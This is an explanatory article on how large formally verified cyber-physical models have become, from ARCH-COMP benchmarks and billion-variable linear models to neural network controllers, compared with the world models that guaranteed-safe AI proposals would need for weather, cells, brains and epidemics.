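# The size gap between verified cyber-physical models and world models for open-ended AI action

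## What a verified model is and how its size is measured

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software, such as a car under cruise control or an aircraft on autopilot. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) describes the usual arrangement as a feedback loop in which computers monitor and control the physical process, and the process affects what the computers calculate. For some of these systems, engineers can prove mathematically that a specified kind of accident never happens. The methods for producing such proofs are called formal verification.

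The proofs are about mathematical models, most of which are small or very regular. Some AI researchers now want comparable proofs about AI systems whose actions have physical, social and economic consequences. A model of those consequences would have to be larger, but how much larger depends largely on what one counts.

### A car that keeps its distance

Since 2017, developers of verification tools have taken part in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. Abate, Althoff and colleagues present it in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* as a way to document and advance the state of the art. Adaptive cruise control is one of the competition's standard problems. The version below comes from Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the volume on neural network controllers.

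A model of two cars driving in one lane describes them at any instant with six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. These are the model's state variables, and its dimension is how many it has. Its state space is the set of all possible combinations of values of those variables.

Differential equations supply the dynamics, the rules by which the state changes. Position changes at the rate of the speed v, speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a, and for each car the acceleration itself changes at the rate

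−2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands and the last term stands for air drag. A car therefore drifts towards the commanded acceleration instead of jumping to it. In the rear car the controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance ahead and the relative speed, and puts out a new c.

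The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The rear car starts between 10 and 11 metres along, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The lead car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. The safety specification, the mathematical statement of what counts as acceptable, requires the gap to stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The horizon, the length of time the guarantee covers, is five seconds.

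### Every permitted run

A simulation computes the run from one starting state and shows whether the gap stays wide enough on that run. The permitted starts form a continuous range, so any finite number of simulations leaves most of them untried, and a proof has to cover them all. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, explains how a computer can do this by moving whole sets of states forward in time. The program begins with the set of all permitted starts, computes every state the model can reach within one short time step, adds those states to the set, and repeats until the horizon. The result is the reachable set, which contains every state the model can reach from any permitted start, under any permitted disturbance, at any moment within the horizon. If this set contains no unsafe state, no run is unsafe. CORA, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition,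 verified the cruise-control problem this way in about three seconds.

Disturbances matter as much as starting states. Another problem in the same report concerns a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend, after which the pilot may choose among several accelerations. Sasaki and colleagues ran it with two kinds of pilot. From an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA verified that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one. Simulating only the first kind of pilot could not have revealed that violation. A model that allows a set of possible behaviours without giving them probabilities is nondeterministic, and a safety proof about it has to hold for every behaviour in the set.

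Such a proof establishes a fact about the model. Lee calls this the Kopetz principle, after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. It holds that any definitive statement about a system's safety or stability is a statement about a model of the system, and that the match between the two is always approximate. The cruise-control proof covers one braking command, −2. It does not cover a lead car that brakes three times as hard, ice on the road, or a third car cutting in. Anyone who relies on the proof also relies on a separate, empirical judgement that the equations fit real driving.

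### Proof without exact prediction

Tools rarely compute a reachable set exactly. *Divide and Conquer* (2017) notes that the reachability problem is in general undecidable for hybrid automata, which are models that mix continuous change with sudden switches. Most tools therefore compute a sound overapproximation, which includes every state the system can reach and may also include states it cannot.

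The two cars show why this is often enough. With air drag included, the lead car never slows by more than 2.06 metres per second each second, so it travels at least 134 metres in five seconds. Suppose a separate analysis of the neural network has established that the rear car never exceeds 30.2 metres per second. Then the rear car travels at most 151 metres. The smallest possible starting gap is 79 metres, so the gap after five seconds is at least 79 + 134 − 151 = 62 metres, and the same calculation gives a larger minimum at every earlier moment. The specification never requires a gap of more than 52.3 metres, so the calculation shows that the cars are safe without predicting where either will be. It also covers impossible runs, such as one in which the rear car starts at 30 metres per second but travels at 30.2 for the whole five seconds.

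This calculation also replaced the network and its hundreds of weights with a single fact about the car's top speed. This is an abstraction, a smaller model that stands in for a larger one, and it is sound if it leaves out no behaviour that matters to the specification. Lee points out that a small nondeterministic model can be practical to verify when a comparable deterministic model is too big because it has to represent each behaviour separately.

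If the analysis of the network had given a looser bound, such as a top speed of 32, the guaranteed gap would shrink to 53 metres, the required gap could rise to 54.8, and the proof would fail even though the car behaves exactly as before. That failure would not be evidence of danger, because an overapproximation can prove safety but cannot disprove it. With a top speed of 50, the calculation would permit a collision from every starting position. Such a bound is true but vacuous, meaning it is too loose to separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

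### From the car to open-ended action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. It uses the term guaranteed-safe AI for a family of approaches in which three components must together provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. In the cruise-control problem, the equations for the two cars serve as the world model, the rule about the gap is the specification, and CORA is the verifier.

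Under this definition, the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the specification, and should overapproximate them where feasible. It need not be a complete model of the world, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. Not everything has to be proved in advance. In their sketch of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues add a backup system and a runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with the model's assumptions and reports mismatches. The simplest backup system is a backup controller, a plain and trusted program that takes over when the main controller can no longer be shown safe.

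It is easy to decide what to model for the cruise controller because its only output is an acceleration, and an engineer can list what an acceleration affects. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) observes that the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, also had a well-defined interface between the system and its environment. It contrasts them with an autonomous vehicle in rush-hour city traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables that need modelling, and where an overapproximate model is likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

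When an AI system's actions are open-ended, the designer does not know in advance which parts of the world it will affect. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on facts about almost anything, such as the user's health or the state of a market. The cruise-control engineer starts with a list of six variables, but the chatbot's designer has no complete list, so any figure for the size of the model is a guess about how many variables it would need.

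### Four measures of size

The number of state variables is the measure that people quote most often. By itself it leaves out a good deal.

A second measure of a model's size is its number of discrete states. *HyLTL* (2013) contains a thermostat model with one continuous variable, the room's temperature, and two discrete states, heater off and heater on. The heater may turn on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must do so by 17. It may turn off once the temperature rises above 21 and must do so by 23. The temperature follows a different equation in each state, and a verifier has to account for both equations and every permitted switching time. Combining components multiplies their numbers of discrete states, so twenty independent on/off switches have 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million.

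The horizon can be measured in time or in steps, and the two measures can rank problems differently. Five seconds of cruise control contain 50 decisions by the network. Another competition problem, a cart on a spring, runs for 20 seconds, but one of its controllers makes only 20 decisions because it acts once a second. Some proofs have no time limit. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that a guarantee measured in seconds is often insufficient, since a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip. They reduce the problem to two main variables, the gap and the relative speed, with the lead car at constant speed. Their rule for the controller always permits full braking and permits anything else only under conditions that keep a collision avoidable. The proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states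 that contains every permitted start and no collision. No cycle of control and motion can leave this set, so the guarantee holds for any number of cycles. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in the theorem-proving volume of the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include a still smaller car model in which the braking strength is an unspecified positive number, so a single proof covers every positive value.

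Nonlinearity is harder to quantify. In a linear model, each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs. Maler shows that this helps because a linear step turns a flat-sided shape into another flat-sided shape, so a program can move the corners and ignore the infinitely many points between them. The v² in the drag term is enough to remove this property. One remedy divides the state space into cubes and uses a linear approximation plus an error allowance in each, but the reachable set can spread from one cube into exponentially many neighbours, and Maler judged the fixed-grid version impractical beyond three dimensions. Linear models can be much larger. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a 125,000-variable model of heat spreading through a block.

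The choice of measure can greatly change the apparent size of a gap. A model with 100 variables has about eight times as many as a model with 12, the size of the small drone in the neural-network category. But if the range of each variable is divided into ten intervals, which is coarse, the resulting grids have 10^100 and 10^12 cells, so the larger model has 10^88 times as many cells.

| Variables | Cells at ten intervals per variable |
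|---|---|
| 6 | 10⁶ |
| 12 | 10¹² |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

By this measure, the gap is a factor of 10⁸⁸. Using a hundred intervals per variable would make it 10¹⁷⁶ without changing either model.

For some methods, the larger figure is the relevant one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from optimal control, traditionally computes a value for every point of such a grid. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) reports that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables, so it uses a neural network to approximate the values instead.

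Other methods never list the cells. A box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, roughly 10³⁰, yet a computer can store it as 200 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each variable. More flexible shapes fit the true reachable set better and can still be compact. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduces one such shape for a class of systems that mix continuous and on/off variables. A single hybrid zonotope represents an exponential number of simpler sets, while its description grows only linearly. Compact shapes can be less accurate, however, and Maler warns that when a program keeps its shapes simple at every step, the small errors may add up until the result is useless.

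The number of variables alone does not determine how hard a proof is to compute. In the 2026 competition, CORA took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of flight for the 12-variable drone, whose equations contain many sines and cosines. It also tried a spacecraft docking problem with four variables, linear equations of motion and a neural-network controller, over a horizon of 40 seconds. The simulated runs looked stable, but the computed reachable set grew too large to be conclusive, and CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds.

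## The largest systems and longest periods verified so far

*Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) checked a property of a model with one billion state variables. In the 2025 and 2026 editions of ARCH-COMP, the largest nonlinear model any tool verified had 15 state variables, plus 27 quantities tied to them by algebraic equations. Most of that difference comes from the models' structure, and very little from computing power.

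### One billion temperatures

The billion-variable model describes heat spreading through a cubic block. Bak and colleagues lay a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points over the block and give each point one variable, its temperature. A region at one corner starts at a uniform temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and everything else starts at 0. Heat escapes through one face. The problem is to find how hot the centre can get within 20 time units.

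In a linear model with no outside inputs, the state at time t equals the starting state multiplied by the matrix exponential e^(At), where A is the matrix of coefficients in the equations. The matrix exponential is the same size as A. With a million variables, it has 10¹² entries and fills about 8 terabytes of memory. With a billion variables, it would need a million times as much.

Bak and colleagues never compute that matrix, because the problem lets them avoid it. The only uncertain quantity at the start is the temperature of the hot region, τ, and the only quantity of interest is the temperature at the centre. Let E be the column of numbers with a 1 at every hot point and a 0 elsewhere, and let C be the row that picks out the centre. Then

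centre temperature at time t = τ × (C e^(At) E) = τ × k(t)

where k(t) is a single number. One simulation, started with τ = 1, gives k(t) at every time step. The possible temperatures at the centre then run from 0.9 k(t) to 1.1 k(t). A linear model responds in proportion to its starting state, so in this case one run covers the infinitely many starting temperatures that would defeat simulation in a nonlinear model.

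The simulation is still a large computation, but it is feasible because each point exchanges heat only with its immediate neighbours, so a row of A generally has seven non-zero entries out of a billion. A's non-zero entries take up 56 gigabytes. The program approximates the solution by multiplying the starting column by A several thousand times. Because A is symmetric, the program needs to keep only the latest few results; keeping them all would have taken 46 terabytes. The rented machine had 40 processor cores and 160 gigabytes of memory. The paper gives the computing time as about 30 hours in its text and 13 hours 26 minutes in its table of results.

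The model has no controller, no disturbances and no switching. The method checks 1,000 instants, 0.02 time units apart, but not the times between them, although other methods can widen the computed sets to cover the gaps. It uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with an error target of one in a million. Validated arithmetic would guarantee a bound on every rounding error, but Bak and colleagues judged it infeasible at this scale.

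Nor do a billion variables describe more of the world than a thousand do. They describe the same block on a finer grid:

| Variables | Highest temperature at the centre |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02966 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01005 |
| 125,000,000 | 0.00891 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00877 |

The last eightfold increase changed the answer by less than two per cent.

A second example from the same paper has many more uncertain quantities. It combines 2,714,654 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, about 76 million variables in all, with eight uncertain starting values per helicopter. The program took 79 minutes to check, at 300 instants, whether the average of one variable across all the helicopters could exceed 0.45. The method can handle so many uncertain values because its memory use depends on their number multiplied by the number of outputs, and here there is one output. But the helicopters do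 not affect one another. If they all have the same starting ranges, the highest possible average is the highest value that a single helicopter can reach, so a 28-variable analysis would give the same bound.

The circuit example is smaller and less artificial. It has 10,923 variables for voltages and currents, a starting state that is uncertain in ten dimensions, and two outputs. The program verified it over 20,000 time steps in 3.8 seconds, compared with a little over 24 hours for an earlier full analysis.

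### Linear models under stricter conditions

The heat problem is now one of eight in ARCH-COMP's linear category. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2025) gives results for two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, over a horizon of 40 time units. The largest version that either tool solved has 125,000 variables. CORA took 2,447 seconds and covered the time between steps as well as the steps, while JuliaReach took 3,217 seconds and checked only the steps. Neither has a result for the million-variable version. A year later, Althoff, Carraro and colleagues report that CORA's time had fallen by about half, to 1,193 seconds, and that the million-variable version was still unsolved. The largest heat model solved with the time between steps included is therefore 8,000 times smaller than the one from 2018.

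Tool developers can tune their programs for problems they know, so the organisers also generate random linear systems on the evaluation server, with unsafe regions placed close to the reachable set. In 2025 CORA solved one with 1,000 variables in 396 seconds. In 2026 it solved one with 5,000 in 27 seconds, using a newer algorithm. Unlike the heat model, these systems have uncertain inputs and do not come from a regular grid. It helps that the organisers choose the coefficients so that, without inputs, every component of the motion dies away at least as fast as e^(−t), which makes old uncertainty shrink by itself.

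Switching and uncertain timing can make even much smaller linear models hard to verify. In one problem, a spacecraft modeled with four state variables approaches a target and may have to abort. In 2025, CORA took 5 seconds to verify a 300-minute horizon when the abort came at exactly 120 minutes. When the abort could come at any moment in the first 240 minutes, CORA took 204 seconds and JuliaReach had no result.

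In the brake problem, an electric motor presses a brake against a disc, and the controller acts 1,001 times in a tenth of a second. The model has four variables and a clock. Both tools verified the full tenth of a second when the parameters were exact. When the parameters were known only to within a range, JuliaReach could prove the property in 2025 for at most 0.0824 seconds. The organisers set the 2026 target at 0.08 seconds.

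### Nonlinear models

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) covers the nonlinear category, in which five tools tried seven problems. Four (Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach) compute reachable sets numerically. The fifth, KeYmaera X, is a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a logical proof. The times below are for the numerical tools that produced a result.

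| Problem | State variables | Horizon | Time in seconds | Missing or partial results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path | 10 | length of the plan | 150–357 | Ariadne; KeYmaera X proved only the limits on the controls |
| Chemical reaction, three versions | 3 | 40 s | 69–6,287 | none |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 7 | 1.5–990 | Ariadne; KeYmaera X reached 0.1, with one parameter fixed |
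| Enzyme network, three starting sets | 7 | 20 | 4.1–1,942 | KeYmaera X reached 0.1, for one starting set |
| Predators and prey | 2, with 2 modes | 3.64 | 1.2–96 | KeYmaera X did not check mode changes |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4, with 3 modes | 200 min | 35–147 | Ariadne; KeYmaera X |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic | 5 s | 311 | all except CORA |

Some of these times are for easier problems than others. JuliaReach treats the disturbances on the car as unknown constants, although the problem lets them vary over time. For the oscillators, DynIbex used what Geretti and colleagues call a partial worst-case analysis. Geretti and colleagues also list CORA in their text among the tools that did not finish the oscillators, but their table gives it a time of 526 seconds and their notes describe how it reached that result.

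Those notes show how much effort five variables can take. One of the five is the coupling strength between the oscillators, a constant whose value is unknown. CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and inserted two artificial boundaries by hand to shrink the reachable set as it crossed them. Without these measures, the computed set would have grown out of control. Ariadne would have needed to split the set too many times to finish in a reasonable time.

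In the enzyme network, two tools computed correct but very different bounds on the same variable. The network settles over time, so a range of starting values should shrink. The variable starts in a range 0.2 wide, and after 20 time units JuliaReach's bound is 0.031 wide and DynIbex's is 2.07. Both tools met the specification, but under a stricter limit, DynIbex's wider bound could have caused a false alarm.

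The power grid is the largest model in the category. It is a standard test network with 14 connection points and 15 state variables that describe five generators. One generator loses its connection for 0.03 seconds, and the tool must show that the whole reachable set later returns inside the starting set. The problem is manageable because the fault is short, the starting ranges are narrow (the generator angles vary by 0.01 in either direction), and the developers used their knowledge of the grid to split part of the error calculation into two subsystems.

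Geretti and colleagues (2026) repeated the same seven problems and added a sixth tool, PRoTECT, but the largest system size did not change. CORA was again the only tool to verify the power grid, in 299 seconds. DynIbex covered half a second of the five-second period, and only with reduced noise. JuliaReach became much faster on several problems, and its time on the car problem fell from 168 seconds to 32.

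Other methods have similar limits. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) gives sound bounds for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability that account for grid error, but its case studies have at most five state dimensions. Researchers have handled larger systems by accepting statistical evidence in place of proof. *SCORE* (2026) estimates which starting states lead a system back to rest. It searches for bad cases by guided random exploration and uses extreme value statistics to estimate what the search may have missed. It handled a linear system with 500 variables within a ten-minute limit, while a method that pairs neural networks with exact logical solvers got no further than two variables. The 500-variable result is a statistical certificate, so it does not rule out every violation.

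### Very large numbers of discrete states

The numbers are much larger in digital circuit verification. A circuit's state is a pattern of on/off values that changes at each tick of a clock. Model checking explores every pattern the circuit can reach, and symbolic model checking does so without listing them individually. Burch, Clarke and colleagues introduced one such method in *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (1990). In 1991 Burch, Clarke and Long extended it to pipelined circuits, which process data in stages, with more than 10¹²⁰ reachable states.

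The method stores a set of patterns as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that checks the on/off values in a fixed order and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It stores identical parts of the chart only once. For example, about 7 × 10¹⁹ patterns of 67 switches have an even number switched on, but the chart for that set needs only 133 decision points because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

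This saving depends on how simply the set can be described. Bryant proved in 1991 that the chart for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order their digits are read in. A multiplier with a few dozen inputs can therefore be harder for this method than a pipeline with hundreds of switches.

The state counts also make these systems seem larger than they are. About 399 on/off switches have 10¹²⁰ combinations, and a computer uses about that many switches to store six ordinary floating-point numbers. A nonlinear model with six variables therefore has roughly as many possible states in a computer's memory as the record-breaking circuit. The circuit is easier to verify because its rules are logical operations with a repeated layout and its state space is finite. The program can add newly reachable states until no new ones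 appear. The set then contains every state the circuit can ever reach, so the proof holds for any number of ticks.

### Proofs without a time limit

For a continuous system, the search is not guaranteed to end. Verifying such a system without a time limit requires finding an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer did for cruise control. Proving that the system stays in the set requires only its direction of motion at each state, so the calculation does not depend on elapsed time.

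The chemical reaction in the table above is a simple example. Three concentrations x, y and z change at the rates

x′ = −αx + βyz
y′ = αx − βyz − γy²
z′ = γy²

The task is to show that the sum x + y + z stays within a narrow range for 40 seconds. Adding the three equations cancels every term on the right, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in half a second and 326 proof steps, for all values of α, β and γ and for unlimited time. The numerical tools took 69 to 6,287 seconds for each version with fixed values, because they followed the concentrations step by step and had to control the error at each step. The short proof shows only that the total is constant, not how much of each substance is present at any moment.

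Where no such shortcut was available, the theorem prover did much worse. For the coupled oscillators its developers had it certify a numerical approximation, and it used 54 million proof steps to cover 0.1 time units out of seven. For predators and prey there is an unchanging quantity, but it is harder to spot:

K = x y³ e^(−x−3y)

where x and y are the two population sizes. Once a person supplies this formula, the prover can confirm in seconds that K stays constant forever. The original problem also asks how often the populations cross a certain circle, and the prover's arithmetic solvers could not settle that. In both 2025 and 2026 its developers wrote down the spacecraft problem in the prover's language and had no proof of it. For the power grid they expect that people will have to write parts of the arithmetic proof by hand.

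Programs can sometimes find the invariant themselves. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a polynomial that is low on all permitted starting states, high on all unsafe states, and never rises as the system evolves. In 2026 it proved the seven-variable enzyme network safe for unlimited time in 4.4 seconds, for each of the three starting sets. It currently cannot handle the cosines in the car model or the mode changes of the spacecraft. For the oscillators, it took 338 seconds to find a certificate covering the required seven time units, and because of numerical instability, that certificate holds only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

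The search also gets harder as variables are added. A general polynomial of degree four has 330 coefficients with seven variables and about 4.6 million with 100. A program can reduce that number by considering only certain terms, but then someone needs a reason to think the certificate has that form.

CORA used a different method to verify a platoon of three vehicles, with linear dynamics and an unreliable radio link, for unlimited time. It computed the reachable set up to 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1%, and checked that the system later re-entered the enlarged set. From there the same motions repeat, so the minimum distance holds forever. The computation took 154 seconds in 2025. The method works because the controllers keep pulling the vehicles back towards the same spacing.

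Aircraft collision avoidance provides an example of an unlimited proof outside a competition. ACAS X, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out for which relative positions and speeds a given piece of advice is safe. Their model reduces the encounter to a few quantities, mainly the horizontal distance, height difference and vertical speeds, and assumes that the pilot follows the advice with at least a certain acceleration. Under these assumptions, they used a theorem prover to prove that an encounter starting in the safe region never brings the aircraft within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

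People did the hardest part of this work by choosing the assumptions, deriving the formulas for the safe region from the geometry of the flight paths, and guiding the prover through the argument. When they compared the region with the advice ACAS X actually gives, they found cases that their theorem did not support. The proof covers advice inside the region but does not establish that ACAS X's advice always falls there.

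### Controllers that are neural networks

A neural network in the control loop adds a second source of error. At each decision, the tool must bound the network's output for a set of inputs, then use that bound to compute which states the physical system can reach next. Those states determine the next set of inputs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes early methods that passed the output bounds to a separate reachability tool and often had large overapproximation errors.

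The cruise controller shows how such errors can arise. Suppose the network brakes hard when the gap is small and gently when it is large. If the tool keeps only the range of possible braking, and not how braking depends on the gap, it has to include the impossible case of gentle braking at a small gap. The next computed set is then wider than the true one, and the error carries over into the following decision. Newer tools track this dependence, at least approximately.

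The systems verified so far are still small. The 2026 competition volume by Sasaki and colleagues, for example, includes a cruise controller and a drone. The size of the network matters less than it may seem, because the tool only needs the network's outputs for states the system can reach.

Researchers can also verify a neural network without modeling what it controls. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of an experimental aircraft collision avoidance system made up of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. They proved, for example, that certain inputs always lead to certain advice. Such a proof has no time horizon because it doesn't model how the aircraft move. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would also require a model of flight and an argument like that of Jeannin and colleagues.

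### The results side by side

| System and property | Size | Dynamics | Horizon | Computing time | What made it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated block, temperature at the centre | 1 billion variables | linear | 20 time units, at 1,000 instants | 13 or 30 hours | local interactions, symmetry, one uncertain value, one output |
| Same block, continuous time | 125,000 variables | linear | 40 time units | 20 minutes (2026) | local interactions, one uncertain value, one output |
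| Random systems, avoiding unsafe outputs | 5,000 variables | linear | bounded | 27 seconds | deviations die away quickly |
| Pipelined circuits, logical correctness | over 10¹²⁰ states | discrete | unlimited | polynomial in circuit size | repeated layout, compact diagrams |
| Power grid, recovery from a fault | 15 variables, plus 27 algebraic | nonlinear | 5 seconds | 5 minutes | short fault, narrow starting ranges, split error calculation |
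| Drone with a neural network | 12 variables | nonlinear | 5 seconds | 33 seconds | few variables, short horizon |
| Enzyme network, one concentration stays low | 7 variables | nonlinear, polynomial | unlimited | 4.4 seconds | a polynomial invariant exists |
| Spacecraft, safe approach and abort | 4 variables, 3 modes | nonlinear | 200 minutes | 35 seconds | few variables, simple feedback control |
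| Aircraft advice, no near collision | a few variables | nonlinear | unlimited | guided by people | simplified encounter, hand-derived invariant |

The very large entries are all linear or discrete, and each has a structure that lets a program skip most of the state space. Nonlinear models without such structure have stayed at around ten variables, and the exceptions needed narrow starting ranges or expert help. Bak and colleagues report that the best tools for linear systems handled about a hundred variables in 2011, and that a leading nonlinear tool of the following years handled about ten. Since then the linear figure has risen at least a thousandfold, even for models with continuous time, while the largest nonlinear model in the 2026 competition has 15 state variables.

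Large models can be verified over long periods, as the circuits show, but only if something stops uncertainty from accumulating: a controller that pulls the system back, a quantity that never changes, or a finite set of states that the program can check completely. These models represent people only in very simplified form, such as a pilot who accelerates at no less than a stated rate.

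## What a model of physical, social and economic consequences would have to contain

Nobody has built a world model that covers the physical, social and economic effects of an AI system's actions together. The best guide to how large one would have to be is the large simulations that scientists already run for parts of the world, such as the atmosphere, a living cell, an epidemic or a national economy. These simulations aren't proofs, but they show how many numbers specialists need to get useful answers and how far ahead those answers stay useful.

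### The atmosphere

Weather is the most favourable case, because physicists have known the main equations for more than a century and forecasters can check their predictions every day. A weather model divides the atmosphere into columns and levels, stores quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at each point, and computes how they change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a global model with columns about 9 kilometres apart. The model has about 6.6 million columns with 137 levels each, or about 904 million points. If each point needs ten numbers to describe wind, temperature, moisture, cloud and rain, the model has about nine billion state variables.

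That is only nine times as many as in the heated block model that Bak and colleagues verified. But the block's equations were linear, and only one of its starting values was uncertain. In the atmosphere, almost every starting value is uncertain, and the equations are nonlinear because the wind transports its own momentum. An error in today's wind puts air in the wrong place tomorrow, which causes further errors.

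Forecasters deal with this by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 40 of them produce a storm, a storm is likely. If none does, a storm is unlikely but still possible, because 50 samples cover almost none of a set with nine billion dimensions.

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimate that day-to-day weather can be usefully forecast around ten days ahead, and that cutting the error in the starting data by 90% would add up to five days. At that rate, another 30 days would require starting data a million times as accurate. Even that would probably not be enough, because errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones. They also found signs of a limit that would remain even if the model and data were nearly perfect.

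*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke et al., 2025) describes a model that simulates the atmosphere, ocean and land together on a grid with points 1.25 kilometres apart. On 20,480 graphics processors, it simulated about 146 days for each day it ran. The grid has about 336 million columns, so with 90 levels and ten numbers per point, the atmosphere alone has about 300 billion variables. The finer grid lets the model compute large storm clouds directly, where coarser models use approximate formulas, but it doesn't make the weather on a given day next year predictable. Climate models run for decades because their users want averages, such as how often heatwaves occur, and these don't depend on getting each day right.

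*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts ten days ahead with fewer variables, about 235 million values on a coarser grid. It learned from decades of past weather instead of solving the physical equations, and it beat the European Centre's main forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The number of variables a task needs therefore depends partly on the method. But 235 million is about 16 million times the number of state variables, 15, in the largest nonlinear model that any tool verified in the 2026 competition.

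### From one cell to a body

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have used cell simulation to show how far biology is from being able to prove that a new virus is harmless. In their comparison, the leading model of 2022 simulated one cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes, while predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. The general point holds, but the comparison is misleading about the cell model and greatly understates the size of the body.

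*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which simulates JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists stripped down to 493 genes. The two-billion figure probably comes from the chemist Zaida Luthey-Schulten, one of the model's developers, who told the graphics processor maker NVIDIA that even a minimal cell requires that many atoms. The simulation is a kinetic model, which tracks the amounts of different substances and the rates of the reactions between them rather than the cell's two billion individual atoms. It uses differential equations for some reactions and random draws for others.

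The 20-minute figure applies only to the version of the model that tracked where molecules were in the cell. A simpler version, which treated the cell's contents as well mixed, covered the cell's whole life. In AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers develop a three-dimensional, fully dynamic kinetic model* (2022), Thornburg describes simulating all the chemical reactions from the cell's birth to its division two hours later.

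By March 2026 the same group had simulated a cell that grows and divides in three dimensions. According to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), the average length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one, an error of about two per cent. The researchers repeatedly used experimental results to refine the simulation, so this match is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds. This model does not follow single atoms either, and it averages the motion of individual molecules.

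More detailed models do not yet cover a whole cell. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a model of the same bacterium in which each particle represents a small group of atoms. The model contains 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules involved in the cell's chemistry. It is 200 nanometres across, about half the real cell's diameter, so it has about an eighth of the volume.

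Human cells are far larger than this minimal bacterial cell. Multiplying 36 trillion human cells by the bacterium's two billion atoms gives 7 × 10²² atoms, but an adult body contains about 7 × 10²⁷, so the estimate is about 100,000 times too small. A human cell also has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, compared with the bacterium's 452, and human cells exchange signals that a model of one isolated cell leaves out.

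The brain is a further difficulty, because a simulation of one has to start from the state of a real brain. In 2024 researchers from Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contains roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the data fill 1.4 petabytes. Software had traced most of the cells, but people had checked only a few hundred for errors. At the same density, a whole brain would have 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses and its map would fill 1.4 billion terabytes. Even a perfect map of this kind would show preserved tissue at one moment, but not which cells were active or how the connections change when a person reads a chatbot's reply.

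### Epidemics and economies

Social models usually represent each person or firm as a separate agent, with rules for what it does. These models can have many agents, but each agent is much simpler than a model of a cell. In *Mitigation strategies for pandemic influenza in the United States* (2006), Germann, Kadau and colleagues simulated the spread of influenza among 281 million people, with one agent for each resident. Each agent belongs to a household and mixes with others at places such as work or school. Twice in each simulated day, the program works out which contacts pass on the infection, for a total of 360 steps over 180 days. Later programs have handled several billion agents, enough for most of the world's population.

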